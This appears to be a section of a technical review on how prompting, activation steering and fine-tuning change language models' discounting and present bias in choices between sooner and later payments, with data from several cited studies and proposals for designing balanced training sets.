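Mazyaki and colleagues did test an instruction about time. Before giving their twelve models the choice list described earlier (20 cents in four weeks against a shrinking sum in one week), they told them either to be future-oriented or to be present-oriented. Their measure, which they call the manipulability of time orientation, is the difference between the average discount factors under the two instructions:

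$$M = \bar{\delta}_{\text{future}} - \bar{\delta}_{\text{present}}$$

Answers to the list imply factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so $M$ cannot exceed 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both reason before they answer, came near that value. The other ten models fell well short. GPT-4o could even discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

The answer format may explain some of these failures. The models had to return only the number of the row at which they would switch to waiting, and a more patient chooser gives a lower number on this list. A model that cannot work through the rows first might associate "future" with a later row and so appear impatient. This is conjecture, and GPT-4o's shift in the wrong direction could also be noise, since its answers varied even when the question stayed the same.

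The number-only answer format also undermines the condition in which the prompt told models to think step by step without showing the steps. Most of the twelve models had no separate reasoning phase in which to carry out those steps, so the condition hardly tested chain of thought for them.

A high $M$ is not evidence of good judgement, even for the two models that achieved it. On the second row of the list, waiting three weeks turns 19 cents into 20, a return of 5.3%, or more than 140% a year if compounded. If the cents stand for sums large enough to matter, anyone with access to ordinary credit should switch to waiting at that row, whatever the prompt says. A model that always did so would score zero, while a model must choose well under one instruction and as badly as possible under the other to get the maximum score. $M$ reasonably measures whether an assistant can adapt to users with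 different outlooks. Measuring a correction would require comparing the future-oriented prompt with no prompt, and even that would measure only patience, since this list cannot detect present bias.

Some of their other prompts made models more or less patient without instructing them to be. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini were more willing to wait when given the role of a finance minister and less willing in the role of someone living through a national disaster. The second shift isn't obviously a bias, since a promised payment is less likely to arrive in a disaster. None of the models became more or less patient when told that they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe. The two reasoning models seem to have inferred a suitable level of patience from directly relevant circumstances, which is closer to what an adviser needs than following an instruction about the future.

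### Chain of thought

Early results on chain-of-thought prompting were mildly encouraging. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, GPT-3.5 chose the earlier reward regardless of the amounts, while GPT-4 considered the amounts but still discounted more steeply than people. Asking the models to explain their decisions brought their answers closer to human ones, though a gap remained. However, the benchmark was human survey responses, and a model could match those and still be present-biased.

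Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the effect in their two small Qwen3 models. They searched each of the 27 Kirby items for a flip point, the later reward at which the model's answer changes. They did this with and without chain of thought, and with and without the persona of a patient with a heroin addiction.

| Model and persona | Items with a flip point: direct answer | Items with a flip point: chain of thought | Median $k$: direct answer | Median $k$: chain of thought |
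|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no persona | 26 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| 4B, heroin patient | 24 | 3 | 0.033 | 0.117 |
| 8B, no persona | 8 | 12 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| 8B, heroin patient | 9 | 13 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Chain of thought made the 4B model (4 billion weights) much more impatient. The medians understate this because they exclude the items on which the model never flipped. On one of these, it took 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week. Its written reasoning repeated nearly the same sentence from item to item, saying that immediate access to money is useful for needs and opportunities. When the later reward was 85 dollars, it also cited possible inflation over the seven days. These considerations are reasonable in general, but the model applied them without checking whether they could outweigh the sum on offer.

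Rios-Sialer and colleagues report the opposite effect in the 8B model, which they call paradoxical patience. That finding depends on the persona. When prompted to answer as a heroin patient and use chain of thought, the model chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items, and its reasoning mentioned building better habits and staying focused on recovery. Real patients in the study behind the questionnaire were more impatient than the controls. Without the persona, chain of thought did not clearly make the 8B model more patient. Its median rate fell only slightly, from 0.057 to 0.046, and the mean rose a little. The number of flip points also rose, but this doesn't measure patience, since an item can lack a flip point either because the model always waits or because it never does.

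The reasoning did not always determine the answer either, and sometimes it favored the opposite choice. In the heroin role, the 4B model wrote that it would prefer 14 dollars today and then chose to wait for 280. On another item, it took 47 dollars today over 924 in 160 days but waited when the later sum was 925, although it gave almost the same argument for taking the money now both times. In the same role, the 8B model chose to wait 117 days for 54 dollars it could have had immediately, and explained the choice as practice in impulse control.

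Models trained to reason may behave differently from small models prompted to reason. *Sparks of Rationality* comes closer to testing this, because it compares Qwen3-8B with its built-in thinking mode switched on and off. Qwen3-8B's choices fitted the theory best of any model's, and in both modes it required a larger premium for a longer delay. The premium at which it was equally likely to wait or not still differed between the modes, so thinking changed a discount curve that was already orderly. But the change isn't necessarily an improvement, and comparing premiums for a single set of dates does not show whether the model would reverse its choice as the first date approached.

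The closest evidence for more recent models comes from the investment choices described earlier, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave to 30 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The prompts used eight framings, one of which stressed long-term thinking. The share of long-term choices varied by more than 20 percentage points across framings in some models and hardly at all in others. The long-term framing was among those on which the models differed most, and a framing could raise the share in one model family and lower it in another. A developer therefore can't assume that a sentence that makes one assistant more patient will do the same for another. When only the smaller payment could meet the deadline, long-term choices were errors, so a higher share of them meant more errors.

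### When a changed answer is a corrected one

A model can give better answers after a prompt simply by following instructions, so the improvement doesn't show that the prompt has corrected a bias. Suppose a model shows the human pattern on the question used by Bini and colleagues, then chooses the later payment in both pairs once the prompt tells it to favour the future. The scoring counts this as a correction, but a model that had merely adopted the rule "always take the later payment" would give the same answers. To distinguish that rule from a real correction, a tester has to include choices in which waiting is wrong.

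| Choice | Corrected model | Model that always waits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow | Waits | Waits |
| 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 in 31 days | Waits | Waits |
| 100 dollars today or 100 tomorrow | Takes it today | Waits |
| 100 dollars today or 101 in ten years | Takes it today | Waits |
| 20,000 dollars in six months or 100,000 in ten years, for a bill due in two years | Takes the 20,000 | Waits |

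The 8B model that waited 117 days for the same 54 dollars would fail on the third row. A prompt that removes present bias should affect the two pairs in the first rows differently. A model with the human pattern already waits in the distant pair, so the prompt should change only its choice about today. If the prompt also makes the model wait for smaller premiums when both dates are far off, it has made the model more patient in general too.

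A good test also needs a control sentence of similar length that is unrelated to rationality, because any added text might shift the answers. The retail-investor role partly serves as this control, and its effect was about as large as that of the rational one. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which personas could bias a model's behaviour without improving its performance on objective tasks, and therefore treats them as experimental manipulations. Its task measures waiting minute by minute. This is less like a textbook question than a choice list is, so it is harder to pass by recalling the expected answer.

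When Mazyaki and colleagues asked models to justify their uncorrected switching points, several replied that they had no preferences of their own and had produced a plausible human answer. A DeepSeek model that switched at the seventh row said it had estimated where people usually switch. It described the step from 14 to 20 cents as an increase of about 30%, although it is 43%, and it switched at the fifth row when the researchers repeated the question. Explanations given afterwards are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. But if these are roughly right, the baseline is the model's impression of a typical person, and the rational-investor sentence is an instruction to imitate someone else. The model may then have no impatience of its own to correct. A tester could check this by asking what a user should do, rather than what the model would prefer. If the human pattern disappears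 with that change alone, the original question was measuring the model's prediction about people.

Prompting can be a reasonable choice when a model only needs to give good recommendations. A bank that puts the same instruction before every conversation, for example, may not care whether the model would be impatient without it. The bank would still need to test the exact wording on the exact model, including on questions that involve deadlines and unattractive delays.

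A developer's future-oriented instruction shares the prompt with whatever the customer writes. The two models that responded best to such an instruction also became markedly less patient when told to be present-oriented, so a customer who mentions living for the moment might unintentionally undo part of the correction. Mazyaki and colleagues gave each instruction separately, so their results don't show which one a model would follow if the developer's and customer's sentences conflicted.

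## Steering internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. The weights and prompt stay the same, so there is no added instruction for a customer's message to contradict. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models. Researchers have tested it directly on intertemporal choices, though almost entirely in one family of models.

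### Contrastive activation addition

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Some traits of the output correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors, so moving the residual stream along one of these directions strengthens the corresponding trait.

Contrastive activation addition finds the direction by subtraction:

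1. Write many questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer.
2. Run the model on each question followed by each answer, and record the residual stream at a chosen layer.
3. Average the recordings for the long-term answers and for the short-term answers, and subtract one average from the other.
4. When the model generates new text, add a multiple of the result to the residual stream.

In symbols, with $\mu$ for the averages, $h$ for the residual stream and $\hat d$ for $d$ rescaled to length 1:

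$$d = \mu_{\text{long}} - \mu_{\text{short}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\hat d$$

A positive strength $\alpha$ steers the model toward the long term, and a negative one steers it toward the short term. The subtraction removes whatever the two answers share, such as the topic of the question. Any other systematic difference between them stays in the vector along with the temporal one.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried the method on seven behaviours, including myopia, a preference for immediate rewards. Their vector points toward myopia, so the correction is to subtract it. They also combined it with system prompts, the developer's standing instructions, to give myopic answers or the opposite. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-weight model assigned to the myopic answer on 50 test questions.

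| System prompt | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Asks for myopic answers | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Asks for the opposite | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Subtracting the vector almost exactly cancelled the effect of the instruction to be myopic. This could help a developer whose customers mention living for the moment. Without that instruction, subtraction lowered the probability only from 0.49 to 0.44. A prompt did about as well, so both were weak corrections of the model's default behaviour.

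The vector had more effect on free text. GPT-4 rated the unmodified 7-billion-weight model's answers at 1.65 for myopia, and subtracting the vector reduced this to 0.20. Fine-tuning the model on non-myopic answers reduced it only to 0.92, though Panickssery and colleagues did not tune that training carefully. The fine-tuning also did not make the model resistant to the vector. When they added the vector to the fine-tuned model, its rating rose to 6.00, compared with 4.38 when they added it to the original model.

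### A time vector in Qwen3-32B

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) built a steering vector for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off. They used 400 training questions with explicit time words. One question is what to consider when developing a roadmap, and its two answers are what the team can deliver in 30 days and what position it wants in ten years. They averaged the residual stream over all tokens in each answer.

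Mráz and Shenk first used the direction as a probe, a classifier that reads a property from activations. It identified the long-term answer in 96% of 100 new questions of the same kind and in 77% of 300 questions without explicit time words. In one of the latter, the choice after a system failure is between containing the damage and redesigning the architecture. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive, so the direction may represent a general strategic tone as well as time.

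A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so Mráz and Shenk also tested whether the vector changes choices. At layer 44 of 64, the unsteered model chose the long-term answer in 76.8% of the explicit test questions. Steering at a strength of +128 raised this to 93.1%, and −128 lowered it to 33.7%. Any vector this large, between 36% and 63% of the residual stream's usual length, might disturb the answers, so they repeated the test with random vectors of the same length at right angles to the real one. These shifted choices by at most 5.6 percentage points.

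The more demanding test used money, which had played no part in building the vector. The prompt described an offer of one sum now or another after a delay, and asked the model which to choose. The later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one, which ranged from 30 to 800 dollars, and the twelve delays ran from one hour to ten years. For each delay, Mráz and Shenk calculated an indifference multiplier that simplifies to

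$$m^* = 100^{A}$$

where $A$ is the share of the range from 1 to 100, measured on a logarithmic scale, over which the model takes the money now. A model that does so over half of the range has a multiplier of 10.

At layer 40, the geometric mean of the multipliers over all delays was 2.67 without steering, 8.34 with steering at −128 and 1.12 at +128. The ratio of the negative-steering figure to the positive one was about 7.4. Across the seven layers tested, this ratio ranged from 4.55 to 14.46 for the learned vector and from 0.39 to 1.69 for random vectors. A vector learned from answers about roadmaps and similar matters therefore changed the model's financial advice. This is good evidence of transfer, but it comes from one model and one prompt wording.

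A steering layer chosen for its effect on one task may work poorly on another. Layer 44 had the largest effect on the test questions that resembled the training set. But in a version of the money task that sampled each answer five times, positive steering at layer 44 lowered the multiplier only from 3.22 to 2.36, the smallest reduction of the seven layers. Steering at layer 32 lowered it to 1.10.

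### How much patience is enough

At 4% interest, 100 dollars grows to 148 in ten years, so someone who can earn that rate should ask for a multiplier of about 1.48 to wait. An over-corrected model accepts less, and might take 110 dollars in ten years over 100 now, although the 110 is worth only 74 dollars today.

Mráz and Shenk plot the multiplier for each delay, and we can bound the ten-year value from their text. At −128 the model always took the money now, even against 100 times as much in ten years, so its multiplier was capped at 100. They report that this is over 56 times the value at +128, so the value at +128 must be below 1.79 and is presumably close to it. A multiplier of 1.79 over ten years is about 6% a year, so at that delay the model steered at +128 looks slightly too impatient by the 4% standard.

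The comparison is rough because the multiples they tested were far apart, with only 1.5 between 1.1 and 2. Someone who discounts at exactly 4% would refuse 1.1 and accept 1.5, so the formula would give her a ten-year multiplier of 1.28, the geometric midpoint of those two multiples. The last two rows of this table apply the same formula to imaginary choosers with fixed interest rates, which makes them comparable with the model.

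| Chooser | Mean multiplier over twelve delays | Share of answers that wait |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, strength −128 | 8.34 | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B, no steering | 2.67 | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, strength +128 | 1.12 | 80% |
| Fixed rate of 4% a year | 1.08 | 79% |
| Fixed rate of 7% a year | 1.13 | 76% |

With the strongest positive steering, a very impatient adviser came to resemble an ordinary investor on these averages, but it did not apply a reasonable rule in every case. The steered model waited slightly more often than the 4% chooser, so it must have waited in at least a few cases when she would not. Those cases are all bad deals, such as the same sum later or an extra 1% after a year or more. The model's mean multiplier was also higher than hers, so it must have refused other premiums that she would accept.

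### Whether steering removes reversals

The results show that steering changes patience, but they can't show whether it removes preference reversals, because every question in the money task offered an immediate payment.

A steering vector could hide reversals without removing them. The chooser with a $\beta$ of 0.9 who otherwise doesn't discount wants at least 1.11 times as much to give up money today, but between two future dates she will wait for any extra amount. She therefore reverses on every offer between those thresholds, including 110 dollars for 100. Suppose that steering lowers both thresholds by 10%, to 1.00 and 0.90. She now waits for the 110 dollars whether the 100 is due today or in the future, so she passes the standard test. But she now reverses on some offers of less money later, which tests are unlikely to include. For example, she would swap 100 dollars in a year for 95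 dollars ten days after that, but would refuse to swap 100 dollars today for 95 in ten days.

If steering lowers a hyperbolic discount rate instead, reversals do become rarer. With $k$ at 0.013 a day, a person offered a premium for waiting ten days will refuse to wait if the choice starts today but agree if it starts a year from now, provided the premium is between about 2.3% and 13%. Lowering $k$ to 0.001 narrows that range to between 0.7% and 1%. The inconsistency remains, but few real offers would fall within the range.

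The results fit this second account somewhat better. If steering lowered every threshold by the same proportion, the ratio between negative and positive steering would be the same at every delay, but the median ratio was 4.9 and the ten-year ratio was over 56. However, short delays may have left less room for change, since a multiplier on this scale can't fall below 1. Repeating the task with the same vector switched on and payments due in 365 and 375 days would test the second account more directly.

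It might also be possible to build a vector for consistency. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) derived vectors for Google's Gemma-2-9B from the model's measured choices between gambles, as well as from contrasting words about risk and safety. A similar method for time could start with offers where a model's choice reverses between near and distant dates, then look for activations that distinguish the two answers. None of the work on time described here has tried this.

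### Where to add the vector

Before trying to steer Qwen3-4B, Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that determine its temporal choices. Their most direct method was activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. If the second run's choice changes to match the first run's, the copied activation carries information that affects the choice.

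In one case, Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only by a sentence setting a time horizon of eight months. The model chose 20,000 dollars in six months with that sentence and 500,000 dollars in ten years without it. They then copied the residual stream from the first run into the second, just before the answer. This closed about a tenth of the gap between the two runs' scores at layer 20 and nearly all of it by layer 24, so in this example the model settled its choice between those layers.

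Evidence from several methods and hundreds of prompts pointed to layers 17 to 35, and especially to attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens) at layer 24. That range is more than half of the model's 36 layers, so the localisation is fairly coarse. The region isn't specific to time either, since a probe there could also detect with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained earlier errors.

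The steering vector was built from 300 pairs of answers without explicit time words. It was taken from layer 26, where a probe separated short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy, but it had the strongest effect when added at layers 19 to 22. At a strength of 20, adding it at layer 21 raised the model's score for long-term answers from 0.17 to 0.72, while adding it at layer 26 raised the score only to 0.40.

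The patching example suggests why. If the model has already settled its choice by layer 24, a probe at layer 26 can read the result, but a push there comes too late to change much. A simpler reason may also be that the residual stream usually grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a push of fixed size is relatively weaker in later layers. But this growth is usually gradual, and the effect fell quite sharply after layer 22.

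The best result came at layer 22 with a strength of 50, where the score rose to 1.39. Rios-Sialer and colleagues say this makes the long-term answer about 3.4 times more likely relative to the short-term one. The score is the difference in average log-probability per token, measured on 20 prompts, so the factor of 3.4 applies to a typical token, not the whole answer. The score also doesn't measure how often the model would choose the long-term answer if it wrote its own response.

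The steered model also answered 13 open questions, such as how a team should handle an organisational challenge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). Steering at layer 19 with a strength of +50 raised the average rating by 2.3 points, and a strength of −50 lowered it by 5.7. The long-term answers mentioned resilience and systemic redesign, while the short-term ones mentioned urgency and immediate steps. Because the rating criteria included time-related keywords, part of the shift may come from words like "future-ready" rather than from giving more weight to later consequences.

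At a strength of 60, the text became incoherent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that activations for time horizons from seconds to centuries seem to lie along a curve, and they suspect that steering far in a straight line moves the model out of its normal states. If so, a method that follows the curve could allow stronger corrections. So far, much of the evidence that time vectors work comes from Qwen3 models and two papers that share an author, Justin Shenk.

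### What else the vector moves

Steering that changes financial advice may also affect the model's other abilities. Mráz and Shenk tested this with TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which the model plans transport, meals and accommodation for each day of a trip. They gave the model 180 requests and measured the share of commonsense checks that the plans passed. Moderate positive steering raised this share, while negative steering lowered it. At +128 the plans got worse, probably because the text was losing coherence.

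The improvement is intriguing, but they don't know which checks changed and report no random-vector control for this task. The decline at +128 matters more to anyone using the method, because the near-normal discounting in the table above came from the same strength at the same layer. Weaker steering would be safer but would correct less of the impatience. The side effects were smaller in Llama 2, where Panickssery and colleagues found that subtracting the myopia vector lowered the average probability of the correct answer on a general-knowledge test from 0.63 to 0.61.

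Attitudes to risk may change too. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found a direction in several models that orders their choices between lotteries from cautious to risk-seeking. Steering the models toward risk-seeking lowered their implied discount rates, and steering them toward caution raised them. How much money they shared with another person changed only slightly. People usually show the opposite pattern, in which the more cautious are more patient. The full 2025 title included the phrase "mirrors human biases", which Leng (2026) dropped from the title of a later talk on the same finding.

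The models may treat a delayed payment as uncertain, so a chooser who minds risk less would also mind waiting less. But the finding that steering risk tolerance changes patience doesn't establish whether steering patience changes risk tolerance. If it does, a vector that stops an adviser from recommending quick payoffs could also make it recommend gambles. An easy test would be to ask the model to choose between a certain 100 dollars and a coin toss for 200, with the time vector on and off.

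Steering can also work on average while pushing some answers the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 sets of two-option questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the resulting vector. A developer can check both before using a vector. The time vector in Qwen3-32B separates explicit answers well, but its accuracy on implicit ones is 77%, so it may be less dependable when a question doesn't mention time openly.

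Many real decisions about time come in sequences, where each choice affects the next. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models decide whether to accept successive job offers or keep searching. A patient job-seeker turns down poor offers in the hope of better ones, so the pattern of acceptances implies a discount factor. The models' choices were less consistent with any stable preference in this task than in one-off games about dividing money, and steering was less effective. If time vectors have the same weakness, success on separate money questions would overstate how well they correct an agent that has to keep to a plan.

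## Fine-tuning on time-consistent choices

Unlike prompting and steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The developer prepares a set of intertemporal choices with the answers a time-consistent chooser would give, and trains the model to give those answers without added instructions. This is possible with open-weight models and with some closed ones, which companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune through an online service.

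A limited search found no experiment in which researchers trained a model on choices labelled at a fixed discount rate and then measured its discounting. The closest is the side comparison by Panickssery and colleagues, in which training Llama 2 on non-myopic answers made it somewhat less myopic. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, trained models on attitudes to risk and list time discounting among the unexplored topics. The dataset described next is therefore an untested design, and most of the evidence after it concerns forecasts, games, gambles and general preferences.

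### Building the dataset

Rios-Sialer and colleagues model a chooser who multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on its delay and picks the option with the higher product. Researchers measuring time preference estimate the weights from the choices, but a developer building a training set sets the weights first and computes the choices from them.

At a target rate of $r$ a year, the weight for a delay of $t$ years is $1/(1+r)^t$. A later amount $L$ is then better than a sooner amount $S$ when

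$$\frac{L}{(1+r)^{t_L}} > \frac{S}{(1+r)^{t_S}}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{L}{S} > (1+r)^{t_L - t_S}$$

In the second form, only the gap between the dates matters, so labels computed this way never contain a preference reversal. The table uses a rate of 5% a year, though the right rate depends on the user and the task.

| Offer | Value today of the sooner sum | Value today of the later sum | Label | Present-biased chooser |
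|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars now or 110 in one year | 100 | 104.8 | Later | Sooner |
| 100 dollars now or 103 in one year | 100 | 98.1 | Sooner | Sooner |
| 100 dollars in five years or 110 in six | 78.4 | 82.1 | Later | Later |
| 100 dollars in five years or 103 in six | 78.4 | 76.9 | Sooner | Later |

The last column gives the answers of the chooser who has a $\beta$ of 0.9 and doesn't otherwise discount. She refuses a good offer that starts today and accepts a poor one that starts in five years. Training has to make her more patient about offers that start today and less patient about offers that start in five years, so a dataset in which every offer starts today would not correct her second error.

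The amounts should vary too, or the model may memorise them. The grid that Mráz and Shenk used would serve as a pattern. They combined eight ratios of later to sooner reward with twelve delays, and multiplied both rewards by each of eight scale factors, which gave 768 prompts. Scaling changes the dollar amounts but keeps the ratio the same. In a training set, 5,000 dollars against 5,500 would then get the same label as 100 against 110, so the model would not learn from these labels to discount small sums more steeply.

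The gap between the dates matters just as much. If every offer has a gap of one year, the model can get all the labels right by waiting whenever the later amount is more than 5% larger. It would then choose 106 dollars in three years over 100 dollars today, even though the 106 dollars are worth only 91.6 today at a discount rate of 5% a year.

Wording and option order should also vary. Some prompts can ask what a user should do and others what the model would choose, with delays given in days, in months or as calendar dates. Each offer should appear in both orders, because a model that always sees the later payment as option B may learn to respond to the letter rather than the delay. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered A in both orders when asked whether it preferred 3,000 dollars or a car, though it consistently chose the money at 10,000 dollars and the car at 1,000. They interpret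 the repeated A as the model's way of expressing indifference. Order may therefore have the most influence on offers close to the break-even point.

### Why some correct answers must be "sooner"

A developer who wants to correct a model's impatience might collect offers that people wrongly refuse to wait for and label them all "later". Using the Kirby questionnaire would produce such a dataset by accident, because even its least generous items, such as 54 dollars today or 55 in 117 days, pay nearly 6% a year. At a target discount rate of 5%, the correct answer to all 27 questions is to wait.

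A model can fit the Kirby labels perfectly by always choosing the later reward, and nothing in the training pushes it to use the amounts. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, GPT-3.5 always chose the earlier reward and responded to the amounts only when both rewards had the same date. A model trained on the Kirby labels could ignore the amounts in the same way but favour the later reward, and it would still pass the usual test for preference reversals.

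To avoid this, the developer can choose the gap first, compute the break-even sum, and set the later amount above it in half of the offers and below it in the other half. At a 5% annual discount rate, the break-even sum for 100 dollars is 105 dollars after one year and about 163 after ten. Mráz and Shenk's grid would need this adjustment, because someone who discounts at 5% would choose the later amount in more than three-quarters of its offers.

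The labels should be balanced within each gap and each starting date, as well as overall. If most one-month offers deserve "later" and most ten-year offers deserve "sooner", the model can do well just by learning that long waits are bad. Offers near the break-even sum, such as 103 or 107 dollars in a year, give the most precise information about the discount rate. An offer of 200 dollars in a year would get the same label at almost any sensible rate.

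### Letters, calculations and pairs

The simplest training target is the letter of the better option. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights to raise the probability of a target text, which here is a single token. Such examples are easy to produce and check, but the model could learn any of many wrong rules that still give most of the right letters.

The target can also include the calculation: "At 5% a year, 110 dollars in a year is worth 104.8 today, which is more than 100, so wait." A model that learns to write out the calculation before it answers may be able to apply the same steps to new dates and sums. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used this format for economic games and computed every step from a chosen utility function.

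Computing the explanations is safer than collecting them from a model. Mazyaki and colleagues asked models to justify their answers to the choice list. One model, which had chosen 17 cents over 20 cents three weeks later, wrote that its switching point reflected a common pattern of hyperbolic discounting. It also misstated the gap as one week. Training on explanations like this would teach the bias along with a justification for it.

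Written reasoning helps only when the model has room to write it. If an application requires a single-letter answer, the model has to compare the options internally, so the developer may want to include examples both with and without written reasoning.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). The loss for each pair is

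$$-\log \sigma\!\left(c\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the same probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $c$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model.

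DPO adds little when the answers are single letters, because raising the probability of A already lowers that of B. It is more useful for longer answers. A developer could write two explanations in nearly identical words, one that discounts both payments at 5% and another that also takes 10% off any payment that isn't immediate. The explanations would then differ only in present bias. If the preferred explanations were also longer or more cautious in tone, the model might learn the length or tone instead.

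None of the experiments below compares these formats on the same task, so it remains unclear which would work best for time preference.

### Correcting forecasts

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, worked on extrapolation bias, the tendency to expect recent trends to continue. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, so that an input $x$ produces the output

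$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W_0$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it has 25 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 16 have 160,000 together. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so running the model takes no extra computation. The whole procedure cost Gao and colleagues a few hundred dollars.

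In one of their two experiments, Gao and colleagues used artificial series in which each value is the previous one multiplied by a persistence $\rho$, plus random noise. The series is pure noise when $\rho$ is 0 and a random walk when $\rho$ is 1. The model saw 40 values and predicted the next two. If the last value is 30 and $\rho$ is 0.6, the best forecasts are 18 and 10.8. Gao and colleagues trained the model on about 30,000 rounds with the best forecasts as answers, covering six values of $\rho$, and tested it on new series from the same six processes. They measured overreaction by regressing the model's forecast errors on its latest revisions. The slope is negative if the model revises its forecasts too far.

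In the other experiment, the model predicted next month's return for companies in the S&P 500 from their returns over the previous twelve months, without company names or dates. The training answers were the actual returns from 2001 to 2011, and the test covered 2016 to 2024. The last column of the table shows how much weight the model's forecast gave to the latest month's return.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Overreaction slope, pure noise | Overreaction slope, random walk | Weight on last month's stock return |
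|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.456 | −0.260 | 0.394 |
| Told to be a rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 | 0.430 |
| Warned about extrapolation bias | −0.438 | −0.150 | 0.234 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.073 | −0.027 | −0.120 |

The rational-investor sentence had almost no effect. The warning helped somewhat, unlike the one Bini and colleagues tried. Fine-tuning reduced the bias far more than either prompt. None of the fine-tuned slopes for the artificial series differs significantly from zero, although the margin of error for pure noise includes a slope of about −0.17, over a third of the original bias.

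For pure noise, the best forecast is always zero. The descriptive statistics show that after training, the model's forecasts one step ahead were close to zero, but the median of its forecasts two steps ahead had risen from 2.7 to 10.1. The overreaction slope doesn't capture this because when the one-step forecast is near zero, its error is just the noise, which no earlier forecast can predict.

Similarly, the original model's average stock forecast was 1.1% a month, which matched the average return, while the fine-tuned model's was 2.9%. The fine-tuned model also predicted stronger reversals than occurred, with a weight of −0.120 on the latest month against −0.048 in the actual returns. But it ranked stocks and months better, because its higher forecasts now went with higher returns instead of lower ones. A developer who fine-tunes on intertemporal choices could likewise remove preference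 reversals but move the discount rate away from its target.

Gao and colleagues trained and tested each setting separately. The tests used new series and later years, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results, but the test questions had the same form as the training questions. It is unknown whether training on artificial series would improve stock forecasts or any other judgement.

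### Training agents on a utility function

Lu and colleagues' work is closer to the time dataset, because they also had to choose which preferences to train into the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees that move before responding. They created a rational agent, which maximises its own points, and a moral agent, which gives half of its weight to what would happen if the other player followed the same strategy. They trained each agent on only 400 examples, varying the payoffs but keeping the opponent's assumed behaviour fixed at human averages.

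Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o reciprocated cooperation 98% of the time. The rational agent never did, which is correct for a player who wants only points. But as first mover, the rational agent cooperated in every session of all six test games, even though defecting would have earned more in five of them under the beliefs about opponents used in training.

Lu and colleagues suspect that the cause is how they selected their training examples. To make the rational agent distinctive, they filled 80% of the training set with games in which its best strategy differed from that of other types, such as altruists. In many of these games, a selfish player should open by cooperating. The agent seems to have learned to cooperate first out of habit, even though its training examples spelled out the calculation.

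The same kind of selection would be worse for time preference. Suppose a developer tries to focus on the bias by keeping only the offers on which a chooser who discounts at 5% a year disagrees with a typical human from the Kirby control group, whose hyperbolic rate is 0.013 a day. That human discounts at more than 5% a year throughout the next 20 years, so if all payments fall within that period, every remaining label is "later", as in the always-wait dataset.

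Lu and colleagues also fitted their utility function to the agents' choices after training, much as one would estimate a discount rate. The moral agent's weight on moral reasoning rose from 0.05 to 0.41, fairly close to the target of 0.5. The rational agent's weight rose to 0.17, although its target was zero. The researchers suggest that this discrepancy could be due to the small training set or the difficulty of estimating the weight from the agent's choices.

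The training used a single game, so other games tested whether its effects transferred. In the trust game, a selfish player who receives an investment should keep all of it. The rational agent did so 45% of the time, compared with 5% for the original GPT-4o. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some points and the other accepts or rejects. With the most unequal split, accepting was worth 15 points and rejecting 10. GPT-4o accepted this split in 54% of sessions and the rational agent never did, so the training had made the agent worse at maximizing its own utility function.

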